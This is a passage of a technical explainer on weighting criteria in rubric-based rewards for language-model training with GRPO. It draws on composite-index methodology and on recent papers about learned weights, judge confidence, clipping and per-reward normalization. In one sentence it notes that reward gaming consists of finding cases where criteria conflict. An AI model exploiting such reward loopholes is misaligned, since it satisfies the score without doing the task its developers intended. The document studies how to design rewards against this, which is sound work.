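Results from coding suggest one reason. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, used rubrics to judge a coding agent's unfinished attempts and predict which would pass the final tests. They noticed that the model writing the rubrics usually found useful criteria but could put too much weight on secondary behaviour and too little on the main way of failing. They then searched for the weights that best matched the test results. On 3,410 pairs of attempts not used in the search, changing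 the weights while keeping the same criteria raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 66.41% to 72.88%.

This is a sizeable gain, but it relies on test results. Open-ended tasks have none, so weights are usually fitted to preferences between responses instead. In an early example, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model check simple statements about a response, such as whether it apologizes or sounds judgemental. They fitted a weight for each statement to a small set of synthetic responses, which they had sorted from ideal to unacceptable, and added the weighted total to the score of an ordinary reward model.

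The OpenAI method could learn weights from few examples because it applied the same statements to many prompts. When a rubric is written for a single prompt, a developer will rarely have enough comparisons for that prompt to estimate the weights. Learned weights also reproduce any bias in the comparisons, such as a preference for long answers.

### Letting the scores decide

Other methods derive the weights from the scores themselves. Principal components analysis finds combinations of indicators that account for most of the variation between countries, and index builders then give more weight to the indicators most closely tied to those combinations. This assumes that the index should measure whatever varies together. The weights can also depend heavily on technical choices. In the OECD handbook's example, university enrolment gets 16% of the weight under one standard way of extracting the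 combinations and 2% under another, from the same data.

The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that maximise its score, within limits. In the same example, the weights of individual indicators ranged only from 0.13 to 0.22, yet Norway rose from 12th of 23 countries under equal weights to fifth, and Singapore fell from eighth to 12th. The method appeals partly because governments have little reason to object to weights that favour them. It would not work as a reward. Without limits on the weights, a response that met any one criterion could get a perfect score, because all the weight could go to that criterion.

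Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, adapted statistical weighting to GRPO. For each criterion, a judge compares every pair of responses in the group, which gives each response a win rate. The method rescales the win rates to run from 0 to 1, then calculates their standard deviation σ<sub>*k*</sub> and their correlation ρ<sub>*kl*</sub> with those for every other criterion. The weight from the data is

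$$a_k\propto \sigma_k\sum_{l\neq k}(1-\rho_{kl})$$

A criterion gains weight if it separates the responses clearly and does not duplicate the others, and it gets no weight if all the responses tie on it.

For example, the first section has four responses: A, B, one that meets every criterion, and one that meets only C3 and C5. If the judge's comparisons follow the yes-or-no verdicts, the data weights are about 40% for C1, 14% each for C2 and C4, and 16% each for C3 and C5. C1 gets the largest weight because it has the least in common with the other criteria. But mentioning fluids now counts for more than listing warning signs, because the formula uses no medical knowledge.

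*MatrixReward* therefore mixes the data weights with the stated ones, in proportions recalculated for each group. Here the mixture gives C1 about 46%, down from a stated 50%. B would now beat A in a weighted sum, but the method's own combining rule puts A ahead, by 0.62 to 0.38. That rule measures each response's distance from the best and worst results in the group. Because it squares the differences, one large advantage counts for more than several small ones.

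Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts, with three to five criteria each, and averaged its scores on four benchmarks of writing and general assistance:

| Source of the weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stated weights only | 60.24 |
| Stated weights mixed with weights from spread alone (entropy) | 61.46 |
| Stated weights mixed with weights from principal components | 62.16 |
| Stated weights mixed with weights from spread and correlation | 63.02 |

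The best mixture's 2.8-point gain is worthwhile, although the same model judged responses in both training and the benchmarks. Switching the judge from comparing pairs of responses to scoring each one separately made a bigger difference, with the full method averaging only 57.86 under separate scoring.

### The case for equal weights, and the evidence against it

Because the many weighting methods bring only modest gains, equal weights may seem sensible, and psychologists made a strong case for them in the 1970s. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued mathematically that replacing the best possible weights with equal ones usually reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected practical cases, such as predicting the performance of graduate students. Adding up the predictors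 often worked about as well as weights fitted to past data, and sometimes better on new cases, because fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in a small sample.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose *K* criteria vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The correlation between the score with weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and the score with equal weights is then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}}{\sqrt{K\left[(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2+\rho\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2\right]}}$$

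Suppose five criteria have equal variance and invented weights of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The correlation between the weighted score and an equally weighted one is 0.79 if the criteria are uncorrelated, and 0.95 if every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5. When good responses tend to meet most criteria and bad ones few, almost any positive weights produce a similar ranking.

For the argument to hold, the predictors must be on comparable scales and each must point in the right direction. They should also correlate positively. In the group of four responses above, C1 has no correlation with C2 or C4 and a correlation of −0.58 with C3 and C5, so the figure of 0.95 does not apply.

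Dawes and Wainer were also estimating weights to predict an outcome, and equal weights are a cautious guess when the right weights are unknown. The weight on seeking care instead reflects a judgement about what the parent needs, which a physician may hold with confidence. Dawes and Wainer's argument is also about average accuracy over many cases. It can hold even if equal weights lead to serious mistakes in the few cases where the criteria conflict, and reward gaming consists largely of finding such cases.

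Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against equal weights for rubrics. Their method is a simplified version of Saaty's. A language model sees two criteria at a time and decides which matters more for the prompt. It answers twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. The more important criterion then gets a fixed ratio α over the other, and a tie gets 1. These ratios fill a matrix **A**, and the weights **w** are its principal eigenvector:

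$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w}=\lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w},\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

If the comparisons are perfectly consistent, λ<sub>max</sub> equals the number of criteria, and contradictions make it larger. When it is too large, the model compares every pair one more time, taking its earlier reasons into account. A rubric with five criteria takes 20 questions per round, and the resulting weights apply to every response to the prompt.

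When GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, accuracy on all six benchmarks was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with equal weights. The paper's headline figure of 5.79% is the largest gain in relative terms, from 0.720 to 0.762. Policies trained with the new weights also outperformed those trained with equal weights. The researchers chose α and the threshold for reconsidering separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate the results. The gain also depended on the judge. On one benchmark of chat responses, it was 2.9 points with the main judge but only 0.3 and 0.5 points with two others.

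Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, also held the criteria and verdicts fixed, but found no consistent benefit from more elaborate weighting. From a baseline of about 73%, giving less weight to correlated criteria lowered accuracy by 1.00 point with one judge and raised it by 0.27 points with another. They concluded that the design of the criteria matters more than how the scores are combined.

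However, they started from a model's ratings of each criterion's importance, on a scale of 1 to 5, rather than from equal weights. Yang and colleagues tested the same correlation scheme, and it scored within a point of the coarse importance levels on all six benchmarks. The two papers are therefore compatible. Separating major criteria from minor ones improves on equal weights by a few points, and once a model has separated them, correcting for correlation adds little.

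These accuracy figures don't measure whether an exchange rate is acceptable. Suppose a model compares the five invented criteria and sensibly judges that C1 matters more than any other, C2 matters more than the last three, and those three matter equally. If α is 2, C1 gets 33% of the weight, C2 gets 25% and the others get 14% each. Listing warning signs and mentioning fluids would then more than make up for never telling the parent to see a doctor. If α is 5, C1 gets 54%, and even meeting all the other criteria can't make up for missing it. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the choice of α decides between A and B.

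A developer can check this before training by finding, for each major criterion, the smallest set of other criteria that would make up for failing it. An expert can then read a response that meets only that set and decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. If it isn't, the major criterion's weight is too low, even if the rubric does well on a benchmark.

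## Measuring how much each criterion really counts

A criterion's weight has no effect in a group whose responses all get the same verdict on it. The criterion's influence also depends on the other criteria, because responses that meet it may tend to meet or fail certain others too. A developer therefore needs the verdicts as well as the rubric to work out how much a criterion counts.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) studies the same problem in composite indices. It begins with a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, weighting each at one third.

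Suppose the three indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. The dean measures each indicator's influence by its squared correlation with the total score, which is 7/9 (78%) for publications and 1/9 (11%) for each of the others. The preprint gives 1/63 for the last two, which must be a slip, since the shares of uncorrelated indicators add up to 1. Publications have seven times the influence of teaching only because staff differ more in how much they publish.

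The dean could fix this by rescaling all three indicators to a variance of 1. But suppose that teaching and administration then turn out to have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlations with the total are

$$R^2_{\text{publications}}=\frac{1}{3+2(0.7)}\approx 0.23,\qquad R^2_{\text{teaching}}=R^2_{\text{admin}}=\frac{(1+0.7)^2}{3+2(0.7)}\approx 0.66$$

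Publications now have about a third of the influence of teaching, even though the weights and variances are equal. Someone who teaches well usually does well in administration too, so those two indicators move the total in the same direction.

### The correlation ratio

A squared correlation captures only straight-line relationships. Paruolo and colleagues therefore use a more general measure that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, the correlation ratio. For an indicator *x<sub>i</sub>* and a total score *y*, it is

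$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[y\mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

The numerator measures how much the average total changes as the indicator changes. An *S<sub>i</sub>* of 0.8 means that the variance of the index is on average 80% smaller among countries with the same value of the indicator than among all countries. If the relationship is a straight line, *S<sub>i</sub>* equals the squared correlation. Otherwise, one has to estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the data.

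Correlated indicators share influence, so their correlation ratios can add up to more than 1. For example, each of the four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index has a ratio of about 0.8. The ratios are therefore useful for comparing indicators, but not for dividing the index into separate parts.

To compare influence with stated weights, Paruolo and colleagues define a discrepancy statistic. Let indicator 1 be the one with the largest weight. Then

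$$d_m=\max_i\left|\frac{w_i}{w_1}-\frac{S_i}{S_1}\right|$$

An indicator with half the largest weight but the same influence as indicator 1 has a gap of 0.5, and *d<sub>m</sub>* is the largest such gap.

One weakness of this statistic is that influence depends on the square of the weight. Even if two indicators are uncorrelated and have equal variance, one with half the weight of the other has a quarter of its influence, which gives a gap of 0.25. A moderate gap therefore doesn't prove that the variances or correlations have distorted an index.

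### What the weights of published indices do

The table shows the results for the 2009 Human Development Index and the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES):

| Index | Indicator | Stated weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| | Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| | School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
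| | Income per person | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| THES ranking | Opinion of academics | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| | Opinion of recruiters | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| | Ratio of teachers to students | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | Citations per academic | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| | International staff | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| | International students | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In the Human Development Index, enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but the same influence, and the discrepancy is 0.63. The four indicators correlate with one another at 0.70 to 0.81, so they rank countries in much the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". They note that the index's developers may have chosen unequal weights to make the influences equal, but they found no statement of this in the documentation.

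The THES ranking's discrepancy is smaller, at 0.42, but harder to defend. The ratio of teachers to students, the ranking's main measure of teaching, has twice the weight of recruiters' opinions but less than half their influence. Recruiters tend to favour the same universities as academics, whose opinions have the largest weight.

Negative correlations can nearly cancel an indicator's influence. The Sustainable Society Index gives two of its five parts, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", a weight of 2/7 each. Their correlation ratios are 0.64 and 0.06, and the discrepancy is 0.91, the highest of the six indices in the study. Some pairs of parts have correlations as low as −0.62, so a country that scores high on one tends to score low on the other.

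The same can happen in a rubric. Suppose the fever rubric had a sixth criterion that gave 1 point for brevity, and every brief response left out the warning signs, which are worth 2 points. If the responses were otherwise equal, the brief ones would score a point less than the long ones. Training would then make brief responses less likely, even though the rubric rewards brevity.

Equal weights can still produce nearly equal influence. The 2010 version of the Human Development Index weights its three parts equally, and their correlation ratios are 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90.

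### When no positive weights will do

An index builder who finds such a mismatch might try to work backwards from the intended influences to the weights that would produce them. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem and solve it for linear relationships.

Let **Σ** be the matrix of variances and covariances of the indicators, and let σ<sub>*i*</sub> be the standard deviation of indicator *i*. The correlation between indicator *i* and the total is proportional to (**Σw**)<sub>*i*</sub>/σ<sub>*i*</sub>. If the builder wants the influence of indicator *i* to be *z<sub>i</sub>*² times that of indicator 1, these correlations must be in proportion to the *z<sub>i</sub>*. That determines **Σw** up to a constant, and inverting the matrix gives the weights:

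$$\mathbf{w}^*=\frac{\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{g}}{\mathbf{1}'\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{g}},\qquad g_i=z_i\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}$$

Here **1** is a vector of ones, so the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The solution is unique, so if any of its weights is negative, no set of positive weights can achieve the intended influences.

For example, suppose two indicators have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, and the second should have a quarter of the influence of the first. If the second has zero weight, the total is just the first indicator, so the second still has a squared correlation of 0.64 with the total. Reducing its relative influence to a quarter requires subtracting it, and the formula gives weights of 2 and −1.

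Paruolo and colleagues applied the formula to five of their six indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index, which was already balanced and doesn't use a weighted sum. Four of the five would need negative weights to give their indicators the stated relative importance. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which would need weights of 0.41 for "sustainable world" and 0.16 for "sustainable use of resources".

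Negative weights would be absurd in the Human Development Index, since a country would lose points for enrolling more children in school. They would be worse in a reward, because the policy would learn to avoid something the rubric's author wants. Whitening, which removes correlations between criteria, can produce negative weights for a similar reason. Paruolo and colleagues suggest, among other practical options, publishing the actual influences, choosing the weights that come closest to the target, keeping conflicting parts separate and changing the combining rule. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017) later developed tools, also based on the correlation ratio, for exploring the effects of weights.

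### From countries to yes-or-no verdicts

The correlation ratio is easier to calculate for a rubric than for an index. A verdict has only two values, so a straight line always fits the two average rewards exactly, and there is no curve to estimate. If a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of responses meet criterion *i*, and their average reward is higher by *d<sub>i</sub>* than that of the responses that fail it, then

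$$S_i=\frac{p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i^2}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}$$

The factor *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) is the variance of the verdict. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the responses meet the criterion, and it approaches zero when nearly all or nearly none do.

Suppose the policy tells the parent to seek care in only 2% of its responses and meets each of the other four criteria in half of them, with no correlation between the criteria. The contribution of each criterion to the variance of the reward is then proportional to *w<sub>i</sub>*²*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*):

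| Criterion | Stated weight | *w<sub>i</sub>*²*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: seek care now | 50% | 25 × 0.0196 = 0.49 | 22% |
| C2: warning signs | 20% | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 | 45% |
| C3: fluids | 10% | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 11% |
| C4: temperature | 10% | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 11% |
| C5: reassurance | 10% | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 11% |

C1 has half the total weight but less than a quarter of the influence on the score, while the list of warning signs has about twice as much influence as C1. If all five criteria were met half the time, C1 would account for 78% of the variance in the total score, because each criterion's weight is squared when calculating variance.

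The shares also hide how unevenly C1's influence is spread, since it has none in groups that are unanimous about it. For a group of *G* independent responses, *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability of a unanimous result as

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With *p* = 0.02 and *G* = 8, this is 0.85, so no response mentions a doctor in about 85% of groups, and the policy learns only about the other four criteria from those groups. When one response in eight does mention a doctor, C1's weight has its full effect, and that response typically gets an advantage of about +2.

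These figures change as the policy changes:

| Share of responses that meet C1 | C1's share of variance | Groups of eight with no signal on C1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 85% |
| 10% | 56% | 43% |
| 50% | 78% | 1% |
| 98% | 22% | 85% |

The first and last rows are identical except for the pass rate, but they call for different responses. A policy that passes 98% of the time has learned to send the baby to a doctor and has little left to learn from the criterion, while one that passes 2% of the time has barely begun to learn it. Doubling the weight of C1 to 10 would raise its share of the variance to 53% in the first row, but 85% of groups would still give no signal on it.

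Unanimous criteria are common. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group, across three small models and four sets of prompts. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, likewise report that policies either already meet or cannot yet meet many important criteria, and that the criteria that separate responses aren't necessarily the ones with the largest weights.

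### Credit by association

Real verdicts are also correlated, so we need to distinguish two measures of influence. The four responses from the first section (A, B, one that meets every criterion, and one that meets only C3 and C5) show the difference.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Correlation ratio | Covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: seek care now | 50% | 0.48 | 61% |
| C2: warning signs | 20% | 0.48 | 24% |
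| C3: fluids | 10% | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| C4: temperature | 10% | 0.48 | 12% |
| C5: reassurance | 10% | 0.01 | 1.5% |

The last column is the covariance between a criterion's own points and the whole reward, divided by the variance of the reward. Psychologists introduced this measure in the 1960s under the name "effective weights". These effective weights always add up to 1, and they show how much each criterion's points contribute to differences in reward. Explaining how to take a temperature has a fifth of the effective weight of sending the baby to a doctor, which matches the ratio of their weights in the rubric.

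The correlation ratio is the same for explaining the thermometer and for advising the user to seek care. For each criterion, responses that meet it have an average advantage of +0.70, and those that don't have −0.70. GRPO reinforces whole responses, and the ones that explain the thermometer also list warning signs and do well on other criteria. In this group, GRPO therefore encourages thermometer instructions as strongly as advice to seek care.

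Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio, partly because a covariance share can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as a share. For a rubric, the negative values are useful. In the brevity example, the developer would see from the negative share that training was discouraging something the rubric rewards. The two measures are equal when the criteria are uncorrelated, so a large gap between them is a sign that some criteria are gaining or losing credit because they are correlated with others.

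### Reward gain: how strongly the judge responds

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right and that every verdict is 0 or 1. Some training methods instead use the judge's confidence as a score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these scores add hidden weights to the criteria.

Their raw score for a response on criterion *k* is the logarithm of the probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the logarithm of the probability that it answers "No". Let *D<sub>k</sub>* be this score, and let *Y<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward gain is the difference between the average scores in the two cases:

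$$\Delta_k=\operatorname{E}[D_k\mid Y_k=1]-\operatorname{E}[D_k\mid Y_k=0]$$

A criterion with weight *w<sub>k</sub>* therefore has an effective weight of *w<sub>k</sub>*Δ<sub>*k*</sub> in the reward. If the judge scores with high confidence whether a response mentions fluids, but with less confidence whether it reassures the parent, the fluids criterion will count for more. In PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the raw scores of the small judge Mistral-7B had an average gain of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9.

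For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is the rate at which the judge credits the criterion when a response meets it, minus the rate at which it does so when a response doesn't. Suppose the judge credits C1 in 90% of responses that recommend a doctor and in 10% of those that don't, and makes no mistakes on the other criteria. The gain is 0.8, so C1's weight of 5 acts like a weight of 4. Responses A and B would tie under a perfect judge, but under this one A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.55.

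To see how unequal gains affect rankings, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts. With *K* equally weighted criteria and an average gain of Δ̄, the difference between responses *i* and *j* is

$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{B}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{E}$$

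In this formula, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the number of criteria that response *i* truly meets, not a correlation ratio. *B* is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal and the judge's scores had no scatter. *G* is the effect of unequal gains and depends only on the criteria that one response meets and the other doesn't. *E* combines the residuals ε, which are the differences between each score and the judge's typical score for a response that meets or fails the criterion.

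For example, three criteria might have gains of 20 for fluids, 5 for warning signs and 5 for reassurance, which average 10. One response lists warning signs and reassures the parent, while another mentions only fluids. Without residuals, *B* is +3.3 in favour of the first response, but *G* is −6.7. The second response therefore wins by 3.3, although it meets fewer criteria and the judge has made no errors.

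### Why equalizing the gains made rankings worse

The obvious remedy is to rescale each criterion's scores so that all gains equal 1. Fan and colleagues tried this using the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. They used two judges, Mistral-7B and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, and two datasets, PointRubric and RubricHub-6. RubricHub-6 has 16 criteria and six responses per prompt, and its labels come from a language model. In both datasets, the correct ranking orders responses by the number of criteria they meet.

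The table shows the percentage of groups that each method ranked entirely correctly, counting ties between unequal responses as errors:

| Score for each criterion | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Raw score | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
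| Raw score with equal gains | 70.3 | 12.4 | 79.1 | 22.0 |
| Clipped score | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Equalizing the gains of the raw scores lowered accuracy in all four cases, by as much as 15 points. Equalizing the gains also lowered accuracy for probabilities. Accuracy for yes-or-no verdicts barely changed, falling 0.7 points on PointRubric and rising 0.7 points on RubricHub-6.

The decomposition explains this result, because equalizing removes *G* but can enlarge *E* by dividing the residuals by the gain as well. Suppose the scores on two criteria scatter by about 3, but one criterion has a gain of 20 and the other a gain of 2. After rescaling, the scatter is 0.15 on the first criterion and 1.5 on the second, which is more than the difference between meeting the second criterion and failing it. A low gain often means the judge can't tell whether a response meets the criterion, and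 in that case a low effective weight is an advantage.

Fan and colleagues calculated the gains separately for each group, using only six responses per group for RubricHub-6. Some gains were probably small by chance, and dividing by them would add noise. The experiment is therefore evidence against equalizing within small groups, but equalizing might work better with gains estimated from many more responses.

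Unequal gains also help some comparisons. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when *G* favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Some gap is expected because *G* is part of the difference in reward. These figures come from the 303 of 417 groups in which every criterion was met by some responses and failed by others. In RubricHub-6, only 121 of 565 groups met this condition, even though Fan and colleagues had chosen the responses to cover different levels of quality.

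### Equal, official and learned weights

If the judge adds hidden weights, a rubric's official weights may not have their intended effect. PointRubric gives "hard" criteria a weight of 3 and "soft" ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues compared these weights with equal weights and with weights from a small neural network trained on correctly ranked groups. They tested each set with two judges and five scoring methods, for a total of ten comparisons. They treated the ranking given by the official weights and the correct labels as the correct one.

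The official weights brought no reliable benefit over equal weights, even though they defined the right answer, which should have favoured them. They raised the share of fully correct rankings in only four of the ten comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in four. The falls were at most one percentage point, or about two to five groups out of the roughly 520 that the percentages imply, so the official weights were not much worse than equal ones either.

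The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and did 0.2 points worse in the other. The network takes the judge's scores for the group as input, along with the type of each criterion, so it can adjust for how the judge behaves. It needs correct labels for training, and Fan and colleagues warn that it can overfit.

### Limiting what one score can do

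Fan and colleagues' method limits how much any one criterion can contribute, rather than equalizing the gains. For each group, it sorts all the scores on all the criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. It then raises scores below the lower median to that median, lowers scores above the upper median to that median, and averages the resulting scores to get the reward.

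If the two medians are *c*<sub>−</sub> and *c*<sub>+</sub>, no criterion can change the difference between two responses by more than (*c*<sub>+</sub> − *c*<sub>−</sub>)/*K*. In the earlier example, the response that mentioned fluids won because of one very confident score. Clipping would reduce that score but could leave the better response's two smaller advantages unchanged.

Clipped scores ranked more groups correctly than raw scores in all four cases in the table above, by 0.5 to 5.1 points. Among the pairs that Fan and colleagues could analyse, clipping corrected 74 and spoiled 35. In 58 of the 74, *G* had favoured the worse response. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit, since a version with no lower limit ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for the full method.

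The results of training were clearer. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, with eight responses per prompt and Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. They repeated each run with three random seeds and evaluated the models on WritingBench, where a separate critic model scores the responses:

| Reward | Average WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 |
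| Raw scores | 45.8 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 48.5 |
| Clipped scores | 52.2 |

The 6.4-point gap between raw and clipped scores is many times the variation between seeds. However, no run used yes-or-no verdicts, which most rubric training uses. Such verdicts already limit what a criterion can contribute, so a developer who uses them shouldn't expect the same improvement.

### Computing actual influence from logs

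A developer who trains with GRPO already has most of the data needed to measure influence. The training log should record each response's prompt, group, training step and reward, along with the verdict on every criterion. The calculation then has five steps:

1. For each criterion, find the share of responses that meet it and the share of groups that are unanimous about it.
2. In each group where the rewards differ, calculate the covariance share of every criterion. If *v<sub>ij</sub>* is the verdict on criterion *i* for response *j*, *v̄<sub>i</sub>* is its average in the group, *W* is the total weight and *s*² is the variance of the rewards, the share is

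$$e_i=\frac{w_i}{W}\cdot\frac{\frac1G\sum_j (v_{ij}-\bar v_i)(r_j-\bar r)}{s^2}$$

3. In each group that is split on a criterion, subtract the average advantage of the responses that fail it from the average advantage of those that meet it. This shows whether training encourages what the criterion asks for, including any credit by association.
4. Average the results over many groups. Since each prompt usually has its own rubric, group the criteria by what they check, using the same tags as in the check of a rubric's balance.
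5. Compare the averages with the intended shares, and repeat the calculation at intervals during training.

The covariance shares in a group add up to 1 if the reward is an unclipped weighted sum. Giving every group the same weight in the average suits GRPO, which scales the advantages in each group to the same spread. Pooling the raw verdicts from different prompts would be a mistake, because it would mix differences between responses with differences in prompt difficulty.

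For step 3, differences in advantage are safer than squared correlations. In a group of eight, a criterion with no relationship to the reward still has an expected squared correlation of 1/7, or about 0.14, and averaging over more groups doesn't remove this error. Chance differences in advantage can be positive or negative, so they tend to cancel out when averaged. A developer who wants correlation ratios for an important prompt can reduce the error by sampling a few hundred responses to it.

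Judge noise is a more serious problem. If the judge in effect tosses a coin on a criterion, about half the responses will pass, and the verdict will have the highest possible variance. It will look very influential, but the influence will be random. *RAR^2* (2026) expresses this in a formula. If *q* is the probability that the judge passes a particular response on a criterion, the variance of the verdicts is

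$$\operatorname{Var}(v)=\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first term comes from lasting differences between responses and the second from the judge's inconsistency. With one verdict per response, the log contains only their sum, so no calculation can separate them. In the medical training runs that *RAR^2* examined, more than 40% of the learning signals came from criteria with unstable verdicts.

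Judging a sample of responses twice is enough for a rough estimate of the second term, the noise, because on average it equals half the rate of disagreement. Suppose the judge finds that half the responses list warning signs, so the variance is 0.25. If the two verdicts disagree for 20% of the responses, the noise is 0.10, and 40% of the apparent influence of C2 is random. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. When the judge in *RAR^2* always chose its most probable output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

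A criterion's influence on the reward can also differ from its influence on the model. *CompoWorld* (2026) splits the GRPO update into one term per criterion and notes that each term's size depends on both the criterion's coefficient and the sampled responses. Two criteria with equal covariance shares can therefore change the policy by different amounts, for instance if one requires a single extra sentence and the other requires a different line of reasoning.

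Finally, a log contains only the kinds of response the policy has already produced. If the policy has never written a response like B, the measured influences won't show that B would earn as much as A. The earlier check on the stated weights is therefore still needed.

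## Rescaling criteria so that the intended weights apply

If the measured influences differ from the intended shares, a developer can rescale the criterion scores before adding them. Index builders have to do this because their indicators come in different units, such as dollars and years. The OECD handbook calls this step normalisation, and the two usual methods are min-max scaling and standardization.

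Min-max scaling gives the lowest value a 0 and the highest a 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-\min}{\max-\min}$$

The range then acts as a hidden weight. If an indicator has weight *w*, one unit of it moves the index by *w*/(max − min), so halving the range doubles the effect of each unit. A single outlier widens the range and reduces that effect. If one country scores 300 and all the others score between 0 and 100, the others fall in the bottom third of the scale and the indicator barely separates them. The European Commission's pocket guide warns that outliers can become unintended benchmarks in this way. It suggests plotting each indicator and considering treatment if the distribution is very lopsided with heavy tails (absolute skewness above 2 and kurtosis above 3.5) or has extremely heavy tails (kurtosis above 10). One treatment is winsorisation, which replaces an outlier with the next highest or lowest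 value.

Standardization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so every indicator has a variance of 1. This would remove the advantage that publications had in the dean's ranking. However, each score depends on which other countries are in the set, and no score changes if every country improves by the same amount. Standardization also makes trivial differences look large when an indicator hardly varies, and it doesn't change the correlations between indicators.

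For yes-or-no verdicts, min-max scaling changes nothing, because they already run from 0 to 1. Standardization does change them. If a share *p* of the group meets a criterion, the gap between meeting it and failing it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Standardizing divides a pass/fail criterion's scores by their standard deviation within the group, which multiplies its weight by 2 when half the group meets the criterion and by about 3 when one response in eight does. In a group of eight, this can raise a criterion's relative weight by about half at most. It helps a criterion that the policy rarely meets early in training, such as seeking care, but gives the same boost to one that seven responses in eight already meet.

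### Summing first or normalizing first

GRPO also standardizes, but only after adding the criteria together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that this discards information. Their smallest example has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards with equal weights:

| Total rewards of the two responses | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
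| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1. Under GRPO, a response that earns both rewards when the other response earns neither gets the same advantage as one that is ahead on only one reward.

Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), standardizes each reward within the group before adding. For reward *k* and response *j*,

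$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{kj}-\text{mean}(r_{k1},\dots,r_{kG})}{\text{std}(r_{k1},\dots,r_{kG})}$$

GDPO then standardizes these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that if the other responses in the group stay fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward, so every mix of rewards with the same total gets the same advantage.

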